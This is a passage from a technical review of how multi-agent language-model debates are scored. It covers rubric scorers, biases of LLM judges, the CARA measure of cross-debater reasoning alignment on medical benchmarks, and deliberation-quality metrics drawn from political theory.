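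The researchers tested the scheme on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge, four options), MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and CUAD (yes-or-no questions about contracts). Each cell gives accuracy with five debaters, first when the earliest majority wins and then with the scorer:

| Debaters | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD |
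|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60.0% → 68.4% | 40.2% → 44.0% | 66.8% → 67.2% | 65.2% → 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% → 73.2% | 47.2% → 48.8% | 67.0% → 65.2% | 64.6% → 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2% → 77.4% | 53.4% → 55.2% | 70.2% → 70.0% | 69.4% → 69.4% |
| Mix of these three | 76.0% → 77.0% | 53.8% → 54.0% | 68.2% → 68.8% | 68.6% → 69.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% → 91.0% | 83.2% → 84.0% | 77.2% → 77.0% | 79.8% → 79.8% |
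| *One GPT-5-mini, no debate* | *90.8%* | *82.8%* | *77.0%* | *83.4%* |

Most of the changes were smaller than the variation between runs, which was typically 1 to 4 points. The clear exception was Phi-4-mini, which gained 8.4 points on MMLU. Phi-4-mini was also the weakest debater, and Bilgin and colleagues attribute its gain to having a strong model as the scorer. When the debaters were copies of the scorer, no result changed by more than 0.8 points.

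This pattern suggests that the results depend heavily on the scorer's own knowledge. One criterion is whether the facts in an argument are accurate, which a scorer can't judge without knowledge of the subject. The prompt printed in the paper contains the debaters' messages but not the question, so GPT-5-mini isn't simply answering the question itself, though the question can often be inferred from the messages. Asking GPT-5-mini directly would work much better, since it gets 90.8% on MMLU by itself.

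The comparison with GPT-5-mini debaters is inconclusive, however, because the scorer rarely had anything to decide. A second round would roughly double the text, but on MMLU five of these debaters wrote only 14% more with the scorer than under the majority rule, so most debates must have ended in agreement after round one. Two further experiments would be more informative. The first would have Phi-4-mini score the arguments of Phi-4-mini debaters. If accuracy rose, the scorer's superior knowledge could not explain the gain. The second would give GPT-5-mini only the question and the debaters' answers, without their arguments. If it chose as well as it does with the arguments, their quality would not be needed to explain the gain.

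### Scoring how debaters respond to one another

Both rubrics can give a high score to a debater that barely engages with the others. Only one of Bilgin and colleagues' eight criteria concerns counterarguments. Bao and colleagues, who developed TrueMAD, wanted to know whether its targeted advice made debaters engage more closely. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the debate so far and grade each new reply from 1 to 10 on three criteria:

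- Rebuttal precision is high if the reply finds a specific error and explains why it matters.
- Evidence independence is high if the debater keeps or changes its position because of reasons, and low if it follows the majority.
- Novel contribution is high if the reply adds something relevant, such as a counterexample, a missing condition or a check.

This rubric can separate B from C in the coat debate. C should score well on evidence independence because it gives a reason for switching, though perhaps not the real one, while B only reports that it agrees. But C might score low on novel contribution because the decisive point came from A, even though a debater should accept a good correction.

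Besides ordinary debate and TrueMAD, Bao and colleagues tested a version of ordinary debate with a stronger prompt. It told debaters to evaluate the other answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions, but gave them no targeted advice. Each cell lists ordinary debate, the stronger prompt and TrueMAD in that order:

| Benchmark | Rebuttal precision | Evidence independence | Novel contribution | Debaters right in the last round |
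|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 3.16 / 3.41 / 3.82 | 4.04 / 4.42 / 5.03 | 2.76 / 3.13 / 3.12 | 29.8% / 30.4% / 35.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.86 / 4.53 / 4.86 | 4.83 / 5.63 / 6.27 | 3.36 / 4.36 / 4.23 | 54.1% / 55.3% / 58.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.84 / 4.99 / 5.42 | 4.49 / 6.12 / 6.93 | 3.11 / 5.17 / 5.12 | 77.9% / 78.0% / 79.3% |

TrueMAD scored highest for rebuttal precision and evidence independence on every benchmark, and it was also the most accurate. But the scores can rise with little effect on accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the stronger prompt raised all three rubric scores by more than a point, and novel contribution by two, while accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The prompt asks for roughly what the rubric rewards, so the debaters may just have sounded like better debaters. Or their reasoning may have improved without changing their answers much. The scores can't distinguish between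 these explanations.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, score what happens when one debater challenges another. Their system debates questions without an agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each debater argues from an assigned worldview and sets out its position as numbered definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. The others challenge particular items, and the defender either refutes the challenge, concedes or defers.

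An adjudicator, which does not know the assigned worldviews, then gives each side a logic score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. The researchers choose how much each counts. With weights $w_L$ and $w_E$ that add up to 1, the challenger's combined score is

$$\sigma^c=w_L\,\sigma^c_L+w_E\,\sigma^c_E,$$

and the defender's score $\sigma^d$ has the same form. The challenge succeeds if $\sigma^c-\sigma^d$ reaches a set threshold, the defence succeeds if $\sigma^d-\sigma^c$ does, and otherwise the exchange is unresolved. Both debaters then receive points:

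| Verdict | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge succeeds | +1 | −1 |
| Defence succeeds | −0.5 | +1 |
| Unresolved | 0 | +0.25 |

A debater's performance score is its average over all exchanges. If it wins one challenge, loses another, defends itself successfully once and has one unresolved defence, it gets (1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.44.

Unlike an overall grade, a rubric lets a reader see what earned each point. In one exchange, a debater called the Supernaturalist claimed that moral responsibility implies free will. The Empiricist replied that people hold corporations responsible without thinking that they have free will. The Supernaturalist answered that it had meant responsibility only in the sense of deserving blame. The adjudicator gave the Empiricist 0.9 for logic and the Supernaturalist 0.4, because the original claim had not included that restriction. A philosopher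 might consider the restriction a fair clarification, and could then dispute that particular ruling.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates on free will with each of three adjudicators, always starting from the same two positions:

| What the adjudicator weighs | Empiricist's mean score | Supernaturalist's mean score | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
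| Logic only | 0.25 | −0.07 | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 0.31 | −0.16 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 0.07 | 0.18 | 73.2% |

The Empiricist scored higher in eight of ten debates under logic alone and in all ten under equal weights. Under ethics alone, the Supernaturalist came first or tied in nine. Giovannelli and Kent regard this reversal as intended, since the system is meant to show which position is easier to defend by a given standard.

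Most of the arguments were about logic and gave an ethical adjudicator nothing to rule on, so the reversal is less striking than it sounds. With the point values above, the 0.25 points for unresolved defences make up roughly three-quarters of the average score under ethics alone. A performance score also depends on the opponent, and a careful debater can do badly against a better one, so it is a poor basis for comparing debaters that never faced each other.

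### Bias and consistency of rubric scorers

All four schemes assume that a language model can grade arguments competently. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested this assumption with 631 opening speeches on controversial topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5, and 23 language models then rated the speeches on the same scale.

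The best models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models usually ranked the speeches more like people did, although o3, one of the most advanced models tested, did comparatively poorly. The strong models were also harsher than people. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches about 4, close to the average human rating, but gave speeches by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

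A scorer's ranking of arguments may therefore be more reliable than the size of its scores. This is a problem for any rule that averages scores. In Bilgin and colleagues' scheme, a scorer that is unusually hard on weak arguments would increase the penalty for an answer with one weak supporter. Fixed pass marks have a similar problem, because two scorers with identical rankings could pass very different numbers of messages.

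Style may also affect the scores. Five of the best-performing models rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the models may have been right. But Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's tidy paragraphs gave it an advantage over the human speeches, which were transcripts of recordings. Their test also covers only opening speeches, so it doesn't show whether models can tell a precise rebuttal from an evasive one, which the TrueMAD rubric and the adjudicator both require.

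Repeating the scoring is an easy check, but it can only detect random variation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models score each response three times, and separately reports how often all three scores match and how well they agree with human ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 541,000 judgements by 21 models and found that highly consistent judges were often severely biased towards responses in a particular position. A model's rank among the judges could also shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another, so good performance on one task is weak evidence of good performance on another. Studies in 2023 found that judges strongly favoured longer responses, but this bias was close to zero in all 21 models.

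Position bias could affect Bilgin and colleagues' scorer, which reads all the debaters in one prompt. Keramati and colleagues avoid this by scoring one message at a time. But both methods ask for scores on several criteria at once, and *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the judgement on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even for the same response. Eight scores, each out of 5, may therefore give much less information than eight separate judgements.

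The rubric's format can also affect the score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, lists biases from the order of the criteria, the labels on the scale and the scores attached to reference answers. It also cites evidence that small changes in wording can alter the verdict on the same behaviour. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests for bias by reversing the scale, converting the new scores back, and checking whether they differ from the original scores by more than repeated scores on the original scale differ from each other. Keramati and colleagues could use this test to check whether 93.1% of messages had excellent evidence or whether GPT-5-mini tends to choose the number 3.

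*Autorubric* (2026) combines several remedies. It makes a separate call for each criterion, shuffles the options, can use several scorers, and includes an option for criteria the scorer cannot assess. Separate calls make a debate expensive to score, because three debaters and eight criteria would need 24 calls per round, whereas Bilgin and colleagues make one.

Adding scorers does not improve scoring in proportion to their number. When Sternlicht and colleagues combined three weak models, agreement with the human ranking improved by 5 points, but combining the stronger models had no effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models that points to a likely reason. The more accurate models tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. The paper also cites evidence that a panel of smaller models from different companies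 can reduce bias.

*Autorubric* also requires a written reason for every verdict. The reasons help a person see why two scorers disagree, but the paper warns that a model may compose them after reaching the verdict, so they are no substitute for human review. Keramati and colleagues name human validation as a next step for their rubric.

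## Comparing the reasoning of debaters who agree

In the atropine example from Wang and Yang, three debaters recommend the right drug for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible explanations of how it works. Only one explanation, that it blocks M2 receptors, is correct. The vote is unanimous, and a rubric scorer that reads one message at a time could find all three clear and specific. The mistakes could still matter for the next patient. One debater says atropine works by inhibiting the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, but drugs that do this tend to slow the heart.

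The example is a simplified illustration, not a recorded debate. Wang and Yang developed CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment) to look for the same problem in real debates. CARA compares the reasoning chains of debaters that gave the same answer, whereas measures such as ROSCOE score a single chain. It doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct, so three debaters that gave the same wrong explanation would score highly.

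### How CARA scores a pair of debaters

CARA works as follows:

1. Keep only the debaters that gave the majority answer. If no two debaters agree, the question gets no score.
2. Split each response into steps at numbered items and bullet points or, if there are none, into sentences. Drop the line with the final answer and any step under 20 characters.
3. Compare every step of one debater with every step of the other. A small language model estimates the probability that the two steps contradict each other. If it exceeds 0.7, the pair of steps scores −1.
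4. Otherwise, turn both steps into vectors that represent their meaning and use the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.
5. Give each step the highest score it has with any step of the other debater. This is its best match.
6. Average the best matches for each debater, then average the two results.

If $m_{kl}$ is the score for step $k$ of one debater and step $l$ of the other, and the debaters wrote $K_1$ and $K_2$ steps, the result is

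$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{K_1}\sum_{k}\max_{l} m_{kl}+\frac{1}{K_2}\sum_{l}\max_{k} m_{kl}\right].$$

CARA averages this over all pairs of agreeing debaters and rescales the result from 0 to 1. It includes the contradiction check because similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two claims are compatible. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, also warn that contradictory claims can have similar vectors.

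Suppose two of the atropine debaters write two steps each, with these invented scores:

| | "A slow heartbeat with symptoms needs treatment" | "Atropine speeds the heart by stimulating β1 receptors" |
|---|---|---|
| "The slow heartbeat is causing symptoms" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "Atropine speeds the heart by blocking M2 receptors" | 0.6 | −1 |

The best matches are 0.9 and 0.6 for the row debater's steps, and 0.9 and 0.5 for the column debater's. These average 0.75 and 0.70, and the mean of the two is 0.725, or 0.86 after rescaling. The −1 lowers the score only by ruling out a match between the two sentences about atropine. It isn't included in the averages because both contradictory steps have a better match elsewhere. The two sentences differ by a few words, so their similarity might be 0.9, and without the contradiction check the debaters would then have scored 0.95.

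Wang and Yang also report the similarity by itself and a contradiction rate, which their formula defines as the share of steps whose best match is −1. Under this formula, a step counts as contradictory only if it contradicts every step of the other debater, so the rate in the example is zero. Their appendix repeats the formula, but the published rates can't have come from it. In one condition the rate is 12.7% and the combined score is 0.953. If 12.7% of best matches were −1, the combined score could be at most about 0.87, even if all the remaining steps matched perfectly. The paper's text describes the rate as the share of best-aligned pairs that are contradictory, so Wang and Yang may have matched steps by similarity first and then checked each pair for contradiction. That procedure would give a rate of 50% in the example.

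Contradictions have very little effect on CARA's combined score. Rescaling the similarity alone reproduces the combined score to within about 0.006 in every condition, so changes in the score come almost entirely from changes in how similar the steps are in wording or content.

### Fewer contradictions and less similarity

Wang and Yang tested groups of three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on a sample of 500 four-option questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and on 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which have 7.5 options on average. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built MedThink-Bench in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. They had ten medical experts select questions that need several steps of reasoning and agree on a written solution for each. Wang and Yang also ran 100 of these questions with Llama 3.3 70B.

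The debates were symmetric, with one round of revision. In a control, three copies answered once and voted without any communication.

After debate, the contradiction rate fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on MedQA and from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench. The similarity of the debaters' reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang call this combination of fewer contradictions and less similar reasoning the consistency illusion. They suggest that debaters delete disputed claims without replacing them with shared ones, or adopt an answer without the reasons for it.

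The combined score after debate was lower than that of the independent vote by 1.32 standard deviations with Llama, by 0.30 on MedThink-Bench, and by 0.08 on MedQA, where the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

As a separate check, Wang and Yang counted how many points in the expert solutions matched at least one step in the debaters' reasoning. The independent vote covered 88.8% of the points and debate covered 80.2%, a loss of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 11.2). Accuracy barely changed on MedQA, where it was 84.2% after debate and 83.8% for the independent vote, and was 41.5% for both on MedThink-Bench. *The Deliberative Illusion* reports a similar loss of facts in other deliberations.

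The prompts may explain part of this. The opening prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, which stays in the conversation, but the message that starts the debate round ends with a request only for an answer in a set format. A debater could reasonably respond with little more than a letter. On 35 MedThink-Bench questions, ordinary debate left no steps to compare with the experts' points, which never happened in the other conditions. Shorter responses would also contain fewer contradictions and cover fewer points, even if reading the other responses had no effect on the debaters' reasoning.

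An independent-reflection control would help settle this, because its debaters would also answer twice. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used such a control for discussions of contested topics. They had 25 agents with assigned personas write for ten rounds, reading either other agents' replies or only their own. In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents working alone. But even the agents working alone lost 44% of their variance in opinion on average, and a before-and-after comparison would have counted that loss as an effect of discussion.

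### Questions left out of the comparison

CARA skips any question on which no two debaters agree. The share of skipped questions rose after debate, from 0.4% to 15.2% on MedQA and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench. This is surprising because debate usually increases agreement, as it did in Shu's experiment on computer programs.

Wang and Yang checked whether these exclusions could explain their results by giving every excluded question a contradiction rate of 100%. The overall rate after debate then rose to 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink-Bench, higher than the independent vote's 10.8% and 16.1%, reversing the original result. They therefore advise against interpreting the contradiction rate without considering how many questions were excluded.

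The worst case is extreme, however. The excluded questions would have to average a contradiction rate of about 52% on MedQA and 81% on MedThink-Bench to cancel the fall, and no condition averaged more than 16.1%.

Their check on the combined score is less informative. They gave excluded questions a score of 0.50, lower than any they observed, and found that debate still scored below the independent vote. But low scores for the excluded questions can only lower the debate average, which favours their conclusion, so high scores would have been a better test. On MedThink-Bench, the excluded questions would have to average about 0.98 for debate to match the independent vote, which is unlikely. On MedQA, 0.91 would be enough, although the difference there was already negligible.

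The exclusions also make the MedQA accuracy figure hard to interpret. If the 76 questions without a majority counted as wrong, the debaters would have needed to get 421 of the other 424 right to reach 84.2%. The figure probably leaves those questions out or counts one of the three conflicting answers as the group's.

### The Grounded Debate Protocol

Wang and Yang wrote new prompts, called the Grounded Debate Protocol, to make debaters engage with one another's reasons. Each step of a response must contain a claim, which is a single medical assertion that could be false, and a ground, which is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. In the debate round, debaters must also agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others, and they must give a ground for each disagreement. The prompts tell debaters not to change their answer just because others disagree.

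In one example, a patient's fasting blood sugar is 140 mg/dL on two occasions, and the question is which treatment to give first. In ordinary debate, a debater writes that metformin would be appropriate and that it agrees with the other debater's reasoning. Under the protocol, it states that two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm diabetes and names the guideline that sets this threshold. Unlike the ordinary response, this gives a reader something specific to check.

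The protocol uses the same number of model calls as ordinary debate and makes responses about 9% longer. The table compares the final responses in each condition:

| | Independent vote | Ordinary debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, MedQA | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.912 |
| Similarity, MedThink-Bench | 0.801 | 0.769 | 0.914 |
| Contradiction rate, MedQA | 10.8% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Contradiction rate, MedThink-Bench | 16.1% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
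| Experts' points covered, MedThink-Bench | 88.8% | 80.2% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy, MedQA | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, MedThink-Bench | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy, MedThink-Bench with Llama | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

Grounded debate had a higher combined score than ordinary debate by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench and 1.99 with Llama, all very large effects. Part of the gain came from the format alone, since similarity was already about 0.835 before the debaters read one another's responses.

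Debaters covered 5.4 percentage points more of the expert solutions after grounded debate than after ordinary debate. But their coverage still fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 88.2% before the grounded debate, while their reasoning became more alike. Two debaters can become more similar by both dropping a relevant consideration.

The protocol was less accurate than the independent vote in all three tests, by 2.4 percentage points on each dataset with Qwen and by 6.0 with Llama. None of these losses was statistically significant. Wang and Yang present the protocol as a way to audit and align reasoning, and don't claim that it improves accuracy. Still, the tests don't rule out a real loss of accuracy. The Llama test had only 100 questions, and the 2.8-point difference between grounded and ordinary debate on MedQA came close to significance (p = 0.061).

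### Shared reasoning or shared wording

A format that makes every debater write the same way could make their responses more similar without changing the reasoning. To test this, Wang and Yang removed the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the responses and scored them again. The advantage over ordinary debate shrank by only 6% to 10%, so the labels explain little of it.

They give three other reasons to think that the improvement is real. The format alone had less than half the effect of the debate that followed. The reasoning was also slightly closer to the expert solutions, which don't use the format, after grounded debate (0.813) than after ordinary debate (0.802). GPT-4o read 50 pairs of responses and rated alignment at 4.86 out of 5 for grounded debate and 4.50 for ordinary debate.

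Removing the labels still leaves the content of the stances. A debater that agrees that a patient's kidneys are working normally has to repeat that claim, which raises similarity even if the claim played no part in its answer. Wang and Yang acknowledge that stances make debaters share vocabulary and logical structure, and regard this as the main way the protocol works. Deleting the sentences that restate another debater's claim would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on repetition. GPT-4o's ratings don't show this, because GPT-4o read the same restatements.

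Human ratings give CARA only weak support. Three annotators with medical training rated the alignment of 50 pairs of agreeing debaters from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with one another but at only 0.26 with CARA's combined score, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 50. Their correlation with the contradiction rate was 0.14, though a good measure of contradiction should correlate negatively with alignment ratings.

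Wang and Yang reply that a high correlation was hard to obtain because all 50 pairs had CARA scores between 0.76 and 0.98, a narrow range. They also divided the pairs into thirds by CARA score and found average ratings of 4.00, 4.65 and 4.71, from the lowest third to the highest. This suggests that CARA can identify the least aligned pairs but hardly separates the rest.

Adding 30 pairs of debaters that had chosen different answers widened the range of GPT-4o's ratings and produced a correlation of 0.55 between those ratings and CARA's scores. GPT-4o gave the added pairs 2 or 3 out of 5, but CARA gave them 0.83 to 0.95, about as high as agreeing debaters usually scored. Wang and Yang say this is intended, because CARA measures the overlap between steps and is meant for debaters that agree. Even so, two medical arguments can apparently support different treatments and still count as closely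 aligned.

Zhou and colleagues found similar weaknesses in five older text-similarity measures, which had correlations of −0.17 to 0.45 with expert ratings of a single model's reasoning on MedThink-Bench. A language-model judge had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 when given the expert solution, but 0.01 to 0.27 without it. Scoring took 52 minutes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and about 62 hours for the experts. CARA takes about eight minutes per dataset and needs no expert solutions, so it is practical for screening large numbers of debates.

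### Whether agreeing debaters should share reasons

CARA treats similar reasoning as better, so it penalizes debaters that reach the same answer by different sound routes. Wang and Yang make this explicit when they classify the 50 correct answers with the lowest scores in each condition:

| Type of misalignment | Severity they assign | Ordinary debate: MedQA / MedThink-Bench | Grounded debate: MedQA / MedThink-Bench |
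|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasoning without contradictions | Severe | 23 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| Majority answer with no reasoning | Severe | 11 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Contradictory premises | Moderate | 2 / 1 | 12 / 15 |

The atropine case belongs in the last row because its explanations contradict one another. It would therefore count as less serious than a case with two compatible explanations. Contradictory cases like this became more common under the protocol that was supposed to help. Wang and Yang argue that the structured format exposes contradictions that vague prose would hide. This is plausible, and it would make the increase useful to an auditor.

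The fixed rules used to sort cases partly explain why the first type disappeared. A case could count as this type only if its similarity was below 0.80. Grounded debate raised average similarity to 0.91, so few of its cases could qualify.

Different reasons can be better evidence for an answer than identical ones. Suppose one explanation has a 20% chance of being wrong. If two debaters give the same explanation, there is a 20% chance that neither has a sound argument. If they give different explanations whose errors are independent, that chance is 4%. If the explanations contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. A measure of the strength of agreement should therefore rank different but compatible reasons highest. CARA instead ranks repetition highest.

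Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that confidence in an answer should increase when different ways of thinking lead to it. This is the intuition behind taking a majority vote over several attempts by one model. Voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Their result shows that agreement on answers is useful, but they didn't compare agreement reached through different reasoning with agreement reached through the same reasoning.

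The calculation also depends on errors being independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* finds that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture are especially likely to share mistakes. The debaters in Wang and Yang's experiments were copies of one model, so even explanations that look different may rest on the same misconception. Philosophers have studied the same issue for scientific evidence. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) defends the value of varied evidence when unreliable sources are systematically biased, but shows that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation.

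People who agree don't always share reasons either. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI (2023)* asked people whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found very different explanations for the same judgement in about 13% of items. *LiTEx (2025)* treats such differences as evidence that several reasoning strategies can be valid. But some of the differences arose because people understood the text differently, so a difference in reasons can still be worth investigating.

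The best evidence for shared reasons comes from models that did not debate. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected three independent reasoning chains from each of four models and merged equivalent steps into a single graph. A step's weight is the share of chains that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. For example, if a step appears in 8 of 12 chains and those premises have an average weight of 0.5, its weight is 0.33. The method selects the answer with the greatest weight, so an answer gains weight when the chains that reach it share steps.

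The method's overall accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same chains. It did better on questions that need expert knowledge. In 58 cases the method was right and the vote was wrong, and in 33 the reverse was true. Medical questions made up 16 of the 58 cases and 5 of the 33, which supports Wang and Yang's view that shared reasons are informative in medicine. When the vote was tied, the method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice.

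Parulekar and colleagues found that comparing the chains' reasoning had no advantage over voting on stories that require weighing evidence, where correct chains often took different routes. On logic questions, this method did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain", correcting one of the vote's mistakes and introducing nine. Correct chains had few steps in common on these questions because there are many ways to show that a statement is neither provable nor refutable. Shared reasons are therefore more informative for questions whose answers have one standard justification, such as how atropine works.

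Debate results also suggest that debaters can benefit from reasoning differently. Bao and colleagues assigned different reasoning methods to debaters in TrueMAD, their protocol for targeted advice. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 62.3% with assigned methods and 58.0% without them. On questions about common misconceptions, it was 81.5% with them and 79.3% without. On competition mathematics, accuracy was slightly lower with assigned methods, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

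Shukla and colleagues propose a score that rewards shared reasoning but also accounts for its quality. It is the geometric mean of four measures: how stable the reasoning is across chains, how valid each step is, how well the steps support the answer, and how much agreement there is on that answer. A very low validity mark would therefore pull down the total even if every chain contained the same argument. The score would still penalize valid chains that reason differently, and so far Shukla and colleagues have published only a plan for testing it.

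Shared steps are also stronger evidence when debaters write them before reading one another's responses, because debaters may copy steps they have read. But independent chains can still share an error. In one tax question from Parulekar and colleagues, which asked whether Alice counted as Bob's relative, eight of twelve chains wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer and concluded that Bob was her uncle. The other four correctly reasoned that she was the daughter of Bob's brother. Weighting steps by how many chains contain them would favour the mistake, although a reader can use the graph to find the exact step where the two groups diverge.

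## Measures of the exchange tested against human judgement

CARA applies only to debaters that reach the same answer. Debaters may never agree on whether a city should ban building along its coast, and no answer key can settle the question. Pitre and colleagues therefore measure how debaters' positions change in relation to one another, then test whether people prefer the debates that score well.

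### Origins in the study of political deliberation

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that political decisions should come from an exchange of reasons and not only from a count of votes. Much of the theory goes back to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his ideal discourse, anyone may take part and question any claim, and participants yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) reviews this ideal and the objections to it, including the objection that it favours people who are good at calm, academic argument.

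Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned the theory into a coding scheme, the Discourse Quality Index. A person reads a debate speech by speech and codes every speech that makes a demand. The seven indicators cover freedom from interruption, the level of justification, appeals to the common good, three forms of respect, and willingness to propose compromises. The level of justification has four codes, shown here with invented speeches:

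| Code | What the speech gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A demand without a reason | The city should ban building on the coast. |
| 1 | A reason with no link to the demand | It should do so because the sea is rising. |
| 2 | One complete justification | Rising seas will flood new homes there, so a ban would prevent that damage. |
| 3 | Two or more complete justifications | A ban would also preserve marshes that protect homes inland from storms. |

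Habermas also required sincerity, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out because a coder can't observe a speaker's true preferences. They treated consensus as "merely an aim", so a debate can score well and still end in disagreement. The scores are hard to interpret because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, researchers have no threshold values for high or low deliberative quality.

Pitre and colleagues take eight principles from this literature. Six concern the exchange and two concern the result. In the exchange, for example, debaters should respond to one another, share influence and not agree too soon. One principle is stricter than the theory behind it because it requires debaters to change their beliefs, whereas Steenbergen and colleagues describe participants who are willing to revise their preferences. A willing participant who hears no good counterargument has no reason to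 change.

### Engagement, responsiveness, influence and balance

In each round, every debater states its position on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A rubric scorer also reads the debate so far and gives each message a reasoning score $q$ between 0 and 1. Suppose five debaters discuss the coastal ban, and every message has a reasoning score of 0.8:

| Debater | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
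|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| *Standard deviation* | *1.6* | *1.2* | *0.4* |

Engagement is the average change in position, weighted by the reasoning score. If $x_a^t$ is the position of debater $a$ in round $t$, then for $A$ debaters and $T$ rounds

$$\text{engagement}=\frac{1}{A(T-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t\,|x_a^t-x_a^{t-1}|.$$

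The five debaters move by a total of seven points over ten chances to move, so engagement is 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56.

Responsiveness depends on whether a debater moves towards the others. If $\mu_{-a}^{t-1}$ is the average position of the other debaters in the previous round, a move counts when

$$|x_a^t-\mu_{-a}^{t-1}|<|x_a^{t-1}-\mu_{-a}^{t-1}|.$$

Pitre and colleagues describe the score as the percentage of changes that meet this condition, and say they also weight the score by reasoning quality. All seven changes in the example meet the condition.

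To measure influence asymmetry, they credit a debater whenever another moves closer to its previous position. The credit equals the moving debater's reasoning score. If $p_a$ is debater $a$'s share of all the credit,

$$\text{asymmetry}=1-\frac{-\sum_a p_a\log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The result is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one debater has all of it. In the example, other debaters move towards V, W and X five times each, towards Y four times and towards Z twice, which gives 0.03. Pitre and colleagues reverse this measure when they combine it with the others, so that a higher score is better.

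Balance is meant to be high when disagreement shrinks gradually. Let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the fall in the standard deviation over the whole debate, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in one round, and $V$ the number of times disagreement switches between rising and falling. With a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero,

$$\text{balance}=\left(1-\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}+\varepsilon}\right)\left(1-\frac{V}{T-2}\right).$$

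In the example, disagreement never rises. It falls by 1.2 in total, and the largest fall in one round is 0.8, so balance is (1 − 0.8/1.2) × 1 = 0.33. If disagreement fell by equal amounts, from 1.6 to 1.0 to 0.4, balance would be 0.5, the highest score for a three-round debate in which disagreement only falls.

Multiple-choice answers have no distance between them, so the measures need different formulas. Engagement counts the times debaters switch answers. A switch is responsive if the new answer has more supporters among the other debaters than the old one. A debater gains influence when another debater adopts its previous answer. Balance is calculated using the entropy of the answers.

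The two outcome measures are stability and welfare. Stability is the share of debaters that would not prefer to change their final position given everyone else's, and welfare is the average change in debaters' satisfaction. For multiple-choice questions, both depend on how many others share a debater's answer, so a unanimous group gets a perfect stability score even when its answer is wrong.

### Debates with deliberate faults

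To test whether each measure detects the fault it is meant to detect, Pitre and colleagues instructed GPT-4o debaters to misbehave in debates about politics. The table shows how much of its normal score each measure lost, with asymmetry reversed:

| Induced fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Equality of influence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters refuse to change position | **81%** | 18% | 5% | 22% |
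| Debaters ignore one another | 21% | **79%** | 7% | 19% |
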